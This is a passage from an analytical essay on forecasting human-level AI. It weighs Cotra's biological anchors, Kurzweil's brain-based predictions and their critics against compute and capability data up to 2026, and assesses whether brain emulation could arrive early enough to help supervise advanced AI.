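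The design would also be very unusual, because the model would spread a brain's worth of computation over so few parameters. It would do about 400,000 times as much computing per parameter as Cotra's neural network anchors assume. To build it, engineers would have to write the part that turns the recipe into a brain, which the egg and the laws of chemistry do in an animal. Nobody has trained a model like this at anything near that scale, so the genome anchor's result is much less certain than its simple formula makes it look.

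### Yudkowsky's critique

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He wrote it as a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters. The first is with Moravec, who predicted in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that human-level machines would arrive around 2010.

Yudkowsky argued that the brain's computation does not determine how much a differently designed machine would need. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He saw no better reason to expect AI and the brain to use similar amounts of computation. The amount an AI needs depends on how good its designers' theory is, so they might succeed with much less than the brain uses or fail with far more. He also expected researchers to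 make Cotra's calculation irrelevant by discovering new methods before anyone could afford the larger amounts of computation she estimated.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, had written in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that Cotra's report was the forecast he found most informative. He replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken the report's purpose, because the anchors need not predict which method will succeed. He argued that if people can eventually afford to build human-level AI even by an expensive method, the date when they can do so is a rough upper limit on when it will arrive, and a better method would only bring the date forward.

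Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. He argued that 2052 is too late for the median if someone will likely first find a method that needs less computation, and that it isn't a safe upper limit if nobody knows how to turn the estimated amount of computation into intelligence. His first point is convincing, and it means the median should have been earlier than the calculation gave. The second is weaker for the largest anchors, because it is hard to believe that people with as much computation as all of evolution would make no progress, though they might still not know what to do with it.

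### What happened after 2020

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's forecast with later events. It uses a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who checked Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model against data from Epoch AI. Crox measured "effective compute," which combines how much computation developers use with how efficiently they use it.

| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
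| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | 1.3 times | 3 times |
| Growth in effective compute per year | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The forecasters had estimated spending and chip prices fairly accurately, and most of their error was in predicting how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly improve their performance at something nobody has built. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Later research found much faster progress on harder tasks, where researchers still had more room to improve.

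Over six years, algorithms become about five times as efficient if their efficiency grows 1.3 times a year, and more than 700 times as efficient if it grows 3 times a year. This bears out part of Yudkowsky's critique, since better algorithms are the kind of knowledge he said would change how much computation AI needs. But Alexander points out that the improvement was fairly steady and measurable, and came without the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky seemed to expect. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median forecast to 2040.

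Comparing the anchors with real training runs has become harder because most leading companies no longer publish how much computation they use. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10²⁵, among the largest totals a developer has published. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶. If the computation used in the largest runs kept growing by a factor of 3.6 a year after GPT-3, as Crox's data suggest, it would have reached about 7 × 10²⁶ in 2026.

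All these totals except GPT-3's are well above the unadjusted lifetime anchor of 10²⁴. By Carlsmith's best guess of the brain's computing power, developers have used hundreds of times as much computation on one model as a brain performs in 32 years, without producing AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work. This is strong evidence against the idea that a machine trained by 2020s methods would learn as efficiently as a child.

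Cotra stated the other anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms, so they should be compared with effective compute. If effective compute has grown 10.7 times a year since GPT-3, it reaches about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2026, roughly a twentieth of the lowest short-horizon figure. This comparison is rough because efficiency gains differ from task to task. If it is about right, the largest models are just below the range in which Cotra thought transformative AI might become possible, and far below the medium- and long-horizon figures.

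Their abilities fit this fairly well. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled person and estimates the length at which a model has a 50% success rate. In May 2026 it estimated that length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the longest its tasks could reliably measure. Alexander concludes that METR's earlier results rule out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and is still not human-level.

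But Cotra's horizon is how long a model must wait during training for useful feedback, not how long a task it can do afterward. Language models learn most of what they know by predicting the next token, and they can now do tasks that take a person many hours. This makes the short-horizon anchor look more plausible, although developers also train recent models on longer tasks, where feedback comes more slowly.

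The growth rate also determines how much the dispute over neurons affects the forecast date. A tenfold error in the computation required changes the date by about one year if growth is 10.7 times a year, and by nearly two years at the 3.6 times a year that Cotra's model implied. If Beniaguev's network were the right measure of a neuron, F would rise from 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10²¹, a 200,000-fold increase. In Cotra's formula, the number of parameters and the number of examples needed to train them would also rise, making the total training computation about 3.5 billion times larger. That would add about 9 years at the faster growth rate and 17 at the slower, if growth could continue that long.

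Current AI systems give some reason to doubt that the correction is needed. A model the size of Llama 3.1 writes programs and answers questions in many fields with a few hundredths of the computation that Carlsmith thought would match a brain. Such models still make mistakes that a careful person would not, and a more capable one may need much more computation to run. But they already do a large part of human intellectual work with tens of millions of times less computation than the single-neuron study would suggest for a brain.

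## What the dispute implies for when human-level AI arrives

A project can be feasible and still be centuries from completion. To predict when it will be finished, a forecaster has to know how much work there is, how much is done, and how fast it is going. Kurzweil thought most forecasters misjudged the speed, and his favorite example was the Human Genome Project.

### Seven doublings

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to finish in 15 years. According to Kurzweil, laboratories had sequenced 1 percent of the genome after seven years, and critics concluded that the job would take 700 years. He thought the work was nearly done, because output was doubling every year and 1 percent is only seven doublings from 100 percent.

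The sum is right, since 1 percent doubled seven times is 128 percent. In general, if people have done a fraction f of the work and that fraction doubles every T years, the time left is

t = T × log₂(1/f).

If f is 1 percent and T is one year, t is 6.6 years. The project announced its finished sequence in 2003, close to the date the formula gives.

Sequencing progressed less smoothly than the formula implies. Laboratories spent the early years on maps and better machines, and by 1998 they had finished only a few percent of the sequence. Then they got faster machines, funders paid for sequencing on a much larger scale, and a company called Celera began competing with them. By the middle of 2000 there were drafts covering roughly 90 percent, so the output had doubled four or five times in about two years. After that it slowed. The "finished" sequence of 2003 lacked about 8 percent, mostly repeats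 that the machines could not handle, and researchers filled in the last of it in 2022. Kurzweil was right that the critics had extrapolated badly, but the record does not show the steady doubling he saw in it.

He applies the same reasoning to technology as a whole. Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, wrote that the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the current rate. One gets this figure by assuming that the rate doubles every decade and counting each decade at its final rate:

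10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

This is correct as arithmetic, but nobody knows how to measure a year of progress, so nobody can check whether the rate doubles.

The genome was also an unusually suitable case. Researchers knew it had about three billion base pairs, and reading the billionth was little harder than reading the first, which is why Novella called it a linear problem.

### The missing baseline

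In 2010 Myers objected that Kurzweil had measured neither a starting point nor a rate of growth for knowledge of the brain, and asked why he had said two decades rather than five years or fifty. He added that calling the growth exponential was not an answer by itself, because a penny in the bank today will not be a million dollars in 20 years. To grow that much in 20 years, it would have to earn about 150 percent interest a year, and at 3 percent it would take more than 600 years.

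The table uses the formula to show how much each unknown matters.

| Share of the brain understood now | Years left if it doubles every year | Every 3 years | Every 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| 1% | 7 | 20 | 47 |
| 0.01% | 13 | 40 | 93 |
| 0.0001% | 20 | 60 | 140 |

The first column of years partly supports Kurzweil. If understanding really doubled every year, two decades would be enough even if scientists had started with a millionth of what they needed, so he doesn't need an accurate baseline. But he has to be right about the rate, because tripling the doubling time triples the wait.

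In 2005 Kurzweil said that scanning resolution and the size of databases were both doubling about once a year. These rates measure how much data scientists have, but Jonas and Kording could not explain their microprocessor even with complete data on it. The data have also often grown more slowly than Kurzweil supposed. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. The record for a mouse is now about a million of its 70 million neurons, so at that pace a complete recording is six doublings, or more than 40 years, away.

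### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who funded the brain institute named after him, and computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked the idea of steady acceleration in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, written for MIT Technology Review. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they argued that the brain gets harder to understand as scientists learn more, because each closer look reveals more variation among neurons. They called this the "complexity brake."

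AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these would succeed by 2045. They expected the brake to slow both brain science and AI research, and they thought duplication would fail without knowledge of how the brain's parts behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* gives their comparison with birds. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer would also have to know how the parts work together.

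A brake of this kind would make a large difference. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 50% longer than the one before, seven doublings take 32 years, rather than the seven years they would take if the pace held steady. If each takes twice as long as the one before, they take 127 years.

A week later, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his book. His main answer to the brake was again that the genome is too small to specify every circuit, so most of the variation Allen described could not be part of the design. He also denied that software improves slowly, citing a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster computers contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms contributed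 a factor of about 43,000.

Much of the variation does come from chance, but a short design can still be very hard to find. The planning problem is less relevant because the programmers who sped it up knew exactly what counted as a solution, while neuroscientists often don't know what a circuit is for.

Later evidence suggests that the brake slows some parts of brain science but not others. Mapping a neuron has become far cheaper with practice, but understanding has not kept up, and nobody can yet reproduce the worm from its wiring diagram. AI Impacts remarks that Allen's claims are qualitative, so we can't use them to judge whether progress will be too slow to meet a particular date. The same is true of Kurzweil's claims about understanding the brain.

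There is a version of the brake for the period after human-level AI, when Kurzweil expects machines to speed up their own improvement. Gwern quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. In that case, Naam wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a successor 70 percent as intelligent as itself. His arithmetic seems to be wrong. If a team of intelligence 1 managed to build an AI of intelligence 2, then by the same rule that AI could build one of intelligence

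2 × √2 ≈ 2.8,

which is an improvement. The next would reach about 3.4, and the series would creep toward 4 without passing it. So Naam's conclusion that there would be no runaway survives his mistake, provided that each generation has the same time and resources as the last. The square is only a guess, however, and with a gentler rule the series would climb much further.

### Kurzweil's record on the brain

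Kurzweil's predictions are hard to score. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives the example of his 2005 statement that computers would "disappear" by 2010. Computers were still there in 2010, but he could point to the tiny ones embedded in other objects and claim to be technically correct. The table covers only his dated claims about the brain and about machines that match it.

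| Claim | Made in | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 of hardware can do the brain's work (10¹⁶ operations per second) | 2005 | Early 2020s | Missed by a factor of 10 to 100 |
| Effective models of the brain's regions | 2005 | Mid-2020s | Missed, though good models exist for a few circuits |
| Nanobots scan a living brain from inside its capillaries | 2005 | Late 2020s | Not yet due, but no such device exists |
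| A machine passes the Turing test | 2005 and earlier | 2029 | Arguably met for short conversations |
| A functioning artificial brain | 2013 | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Scientists know the brain's basic principles | 2010 | About 2030 | Not yet due, and hard to judge |
| Uploading of a person | 2005 | End of the 2030s | Not yet due |

The factor in the first row depends on the precision of the operations counted. A graphics card that costs one or two thousand dollars performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second at ordinary precision, and perhaps ten times as many at the low precision that AI programs can use.

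The table omits the ten-year date that Myers mocked in his first post, because Kurzweil disowned it. The date for an artificial brain is from Kurzweil's interview with O'Keefe, in which he said that computers were already ahead of people in logical thinking but still behind in emotional intelligence.

Kurzweil's forecast about the Turing test is his most successful so far. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, a language model told to play a character, took the model for the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil has a bet on a harder version, with interviews lasting two hours. But in 2005 he expected the program that passed to be a functional simulation of human intelligence, built once scientists understood the brain. He thought its success would confirm which details a scanner must record for uploading.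 If a language model wins the bet, he will have been right about the date for the wrong reason, and the win won't confirm which details to record, a step he considered necessary for uploading.

So the predictions about the brain whose deadlines have passed were wrong, while the one about behavior is close to coming true ahead of schedule. We would expect roughly this if AI had stopped depending on brain science.

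### What AI took from neuroscience

The table lists some of the ideas behind current AI.

| Idea | What the study of brains contributed |
|---|---|
| Artificial neural networks (1943 and 1958) | The basic idea |
| Convolutional networks, which detect the same feature anywhere in an image (1980s) | Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex, though no brain is known to share identical weights across positions |
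| Temporal-difference learning, which learns from changes in expected reward (1988) | Psychologists' studies of conditioning; the match with dopamine neurons came about a decade later |
| Backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each weight (1986) | Very little |
| The transformer, the design behind most language models (2017) | Very little |
| Scaling laws, which predict gains from more data and computation (2020) | Nothing |

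Backpropagation is the most awkward example for the argument from the brain. Almost every current AI system learns by it, but Kurzweil himself wrote in 2005 that it was not a feasible model of how real neurons learn, because mammals' brains do not seem to have the backward connections it would need.

Demis Hassabis and his colleagues at DeepMind gave neuroscience more credit in 2017. They pointed to experience replay, in which a program learns from stored memories of earlier attempts, much as the hippocampus replays recent events during sleep. But the engineer Long-Ji Lin had used experience replay in 1992, two years before researchers reported clear evidence of hippocampal replay in sleeping rats. The neuroscientist Samuel Gershman argued in 2024 that ideas have mostly passed from AI to neuroscience. The record since 2012 supports him. Neuroscience supplied the starting point, but engineers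 have found most of the later improvements through mathematics and trial and error.

Allen and Greaves were therefore right about two of their three routes, at least so far, and wrong to treat the third as equally slow. They wrote a year before a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the present boom. METR's tests give one measure of progress since then. In 2023, GPT-4 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes. By May 2026, the best model did so on tasks that take 16 hours or more. The task length doubled about eight times in three years, or once every five months.

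AI researchers have measured a starting point and a rate of progress, which is part of what Myers demanded for the brain. The end point is still a guess. Suppose it were a task that takes a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. Sixteen hours is 0.8 percent of that, so AI would be seven doublings away, by coincidence the same number as in Kurzweil's genome example. At five months each, the doublings would take until spring 2029. If the first took five months and each later one took 50 percent longer than the one before, they would take until late 2039. Nobody has shown that an AI able to do year-long software tasks half the time could also do nearly all other intellectual work, and METR would need longer tasks to keep following the trend. Still, a forecaster can check this kind of trend every few months without waiting for advances in neuroscience.

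### Two inferences that no longer work

Kurzweil argued in 2005 that the brain was simple enough to understand soon, so human-level AI was near. Many of his critics argued that the brain was very hard to understand, so human-level AI must be far off. Both arguments depend on the assumption that engineers have to understand intelligence before they can build it.

Training removes much of the need to understand how a system will work before building it. Engineers choose only a general design and a measure of success, and they don't have to know what each weight is for. Companies have built language models, for example, even though researchers still lack a complete theory of language.

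Myers could be right about everything he says about proteins and pyramidal neurons, and human-level AI might still arrive in 2030, so the biological case for pessimism is weaker than most biologists seem to realize. But the arrival of human-level AI in 2029 would not support Kurzweil's claims about the brain either. It would not show that the brain has a simple design, just as airplanes did not show that birds have one.

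### Could learning from data be intractable?

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and her colleagues claim that this route is blocked too. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they imagine an engineer who can draw as many accurate examples of human behavior as she likes. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that behaves appropriately a little more often than chance:

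P(A(s) is in Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε.

Here s is a situation, Bₛ is the set of behaviors appropriate in it, B is the set of all possible behaviors, and ε is a small margin. Van Rooij and her colleagues prove that any method that always finds such a program efficiently could also efficiently solve a class of problems called NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve these problems efficiently. If they are right, the time required would grow so fast with the complexity of the situations that no realistic amount of computing would be enough. Because ε is small, the result applies even to a poor imitation.

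Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied the same year that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof concerns a method that must work for any pattern relating situations to behavior, including patterns contrived to be as hard to learn as possible. Human behavior is one particular pattern, and much of it is regular. Guerzhoy added that repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and accounting for the fact that a given learning system learns some patterns much more easily than others.

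This reply seems right. Hiesinger's argument from the Game of Life had the same weakness, since a result about every possible case need not apply to the one we care about. Language models also pose a problem for the theorem, because they have learned from examples to predict what people will write far better than chance. Van Rooij could answer that predicting text is a small part of human cognition, and that the theorem shows how difficulty grows but not where it becomes prohibitive. Both points are fair, but the second also means that forecasters can't use the theorem to tell whether training will fail before human-level AI or long after it.

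### Why the brain may still matter

The best reasons for AI researchers to keep studying the brain concern things it does better than their machines.

People learn from much less data than language models do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 100,000 times as many. Since 2023 researchers have held a contest called BabyLM, which limits each model's training data to 100 million words. The best entries come close to people on tests of grammar but learn far less about the world. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because children also see, touch and ask questions, and they start with whatever evolution put into the genome. But if AI developers run short of good data for some kinds of work, the brain is proof that a method needing less data exists.

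The brain also uses little energy. At 20 watts, it consumes about 5.6 megawatt-hours in 32 years. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours on chips that each draw up to 700 watts, so it may have used nearly 4,000 times as much energy. The brain's advantage disappears once the model is trained, because the developer can then copy it for free. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a typical chatbot answer uses about 0.3 watt-hours, which a human brain uses in less than a minute. Energy limits how fast companies can build larger models, but it does not make a machine's work more expensive than a person's.

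Continual learning may be the most serious gap. A person in a new job learns from mistakes, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, and training it further on something new tends to make it lose some of what it knew. Developers get around this by letting the model keep notes or giving it a long record of earlier work to read. This works surprisingly well for tasks that last hours, but it is uncertain whether it will work for a job that lasts years. Neuroscientists have a theory of how the brain learns continually, in which the hippocampus learns quickly and teaches the neocortex slowly, but nobody has turned it into a method that large AI companies rely on. Brain emulation offers no quick answer, since nearly all the brain models built so far, including that of the fly, also have fixed connections.

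If one of these gaps turned out to be the last obstacle to human-level AI, and studying the brain were the easiest way to close it, neuroscience would affect the arrival date after all. But engineers might equally well find their own solution, as they usually have in the past.

### Current forecasts and what they assume

Forecasters often give different dates because they are forecasting different things.

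| Forecast | Target | Date | Does it use a premise about the brain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, human-level AI | AI as able as the most skilled people in most fields | 2029 | In 2005, yes; now hardly |
| Kurzweil, singularity | People merge with AI and become a million times more intelligent | 2045 | Yes |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and a reading test, and learns a video game | Late 2020s | No |
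| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | Early 2030s | No |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | No particular premise |
| Cotra, revised in 2022 | AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 2040 | Yes, the brain's processing rate |

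Kurzweil defined human-level intelligence in an interview reported in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*. His definition is stricter than doing nearly all the intellectual work that people can do, because it requires matching the most skilled people in a field. He treats artificial general intelligence as slightly different from human-level intelligence, but expects both in the same year.

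Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and see how they turn out. Its forecasters' dates have moved by decades since 2020, almost entirely in response to new AI systems. The survey by Katja Grace and her colleagues is the largest of its kind, with 2,778 researchers, but it is three years old, and their survey a year earlier had found a median of 2060. In the later survey, they also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, which sounds like much the same question, and got a median of 2116. Such a large gap suggests that many respondents had not thought hard about either question.

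The 2045 date is the one that still uses the brain most directly. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) quotes him as saying that by then people will have fully merged with AI. That requires devices that connect with the brain far more closely than any existing implant. But according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the date itself came mostly from extrapolating hardware. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ operations per second in the early 2030s. With a trillion dollars of spending a year, that makes

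10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ operations per second,

which is about what ten billion brains perform at his estimate of 10¹⁶ each. By the mid-2040s he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶, so that a year's new computers would outdo all human brains a billion times over.

This calculation uses the brain only as a unit of measurement. Computing would have to become a billion times cheaper in about 13 years, so a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's processing rate would shift the date by less than 18 months. The assumed growth rate is the weak part of the calculation. Kurzweil told Science Friday that technology had kept to the same exponential pace for 81 years, but lately the computation a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled only every two or three years. At that rate, a billionfold improvement would take about 75 years.

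### Whether emulation could arrive in time

Some people who worry about advanced AI hope that brain emulation could make its arrival safer. Society might copy a few trusted people, rather than trust an unfamiliar machine, and run the copies fast enough to supervise AI or do the research that makes it safe.

The dates make it unlikely that brain emulation will arrive before advanced AI. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, and even that would be a generic brain without any particular person's memories. Most of the forecasts in the table put advanced AI earlier. Emulation could come first only if someone spent roughly as much on it as companies now spend on AI, or if governments halted AI development for many years.

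Advanced AI could speed up emulation by tracing neurons and designing experiments, but much of the remaining work is physical. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before researchers can study how their synapses change. Preparing and slicing a brain destroys it, so researchers would want to emulate a mouse before killing a human volunteer. At the speed of the LICONN experiment, one microscope would take about 900,000 years to image a human brain. Existing optics collect data 56 times as fast, though not yet at the required resolution. If they reached that resolution at the same speed, 16,000 microscopes could image the brain in a year. Even if everything went well, the first emulation would probably arrive a year or more after the AI it was meant to supervise.

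Emulating a human brain would also be expensive. Even with shortcuts such as updating each synapse only when a signal reaches it, an emulation that could learn might need 10,000 to 40,000 GPUs. With 20,000 of them, at about $2 an hour each, an hour of one person's thought would cost $40,000, 200 times the fee of a professional who charges $200 an hour. Running the emulation faster would reduce this, but only up to about five times human speed, because the chips must exchange signals after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time and would hardly have time to do so at higher speeds. At five times human speed, an hour of thought would still cost $8,000. The same 20,000 GPUs could run more than a thousand copies of a large language model.

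Errors in the copy could also make an emulation of a trustworthy person untrustworthy without its makers noticing. Small chemical changes, such as those from alcohol or lack of sleep, alter a person's judgment without making them incoherent. Slightly wrong rules for changing the emulation's synapses might have a similar effect.

Emulation has its best chance if governments agree to pause AI and the pause might not last. Suppose it has a chance h of collapsing each month and an emulation takes T months to finish. If work done beforehand makes the emulation ready Δ months sooner, the chance that this makes the difference is about

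hΔe^(−hT),

which is greatest when h = 1/T, and then equals Δ/(2.7T). If T is 12 months and the early work saves ten days, the chance is at most 1 percent. If it saves three months, the chance is nearly 10 percent. The smaller saving seems more likely, because advanced AI could repeat most of the early work quickly, but nobody has a reliable estimate. A pause long enough to matter is also far from certain.

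### How each premise affects the date

The table shows what would happen to a forecast of human-level AI by each route if one premise were false and the others true.

| If this premise is false | Learning the brain's principles | Copying a brain | Training AI that owes little to the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computers can simulate the brain closely enough | Later, and perhaps only with new hardware | Impossible on ordinary computers | No change, unless intelligence needs whatever they can't simulate |
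| The brain's innate design is small | Much later | Little change, because the copy is of a grown brain | No change, except to forecasts that use the genome anchor |
| The neocortex repeats a few kinds of module | Later | Somewhat later, because there are more kinds of cell to measure | No change |
| Brain measurement keeps improving exponentially | Later | Much later | No change |
| Scientists can tell what neurons do from their structure | Later | Much later, because recording every neuron is so hard | No change |
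| About 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to match the brain | Later, if the principles themselves need more computation | Little change, because measurement takes longer than building computers | Up to 9 to 17 years later in forecasts based on the brain's processing rate; no change in others |
| Machines can learn human abilities from data in a reasonable time | Much later, because the finished machine must still learn | No change if the copy includes what an adult has learned | Human-level AI does not arrive this way |
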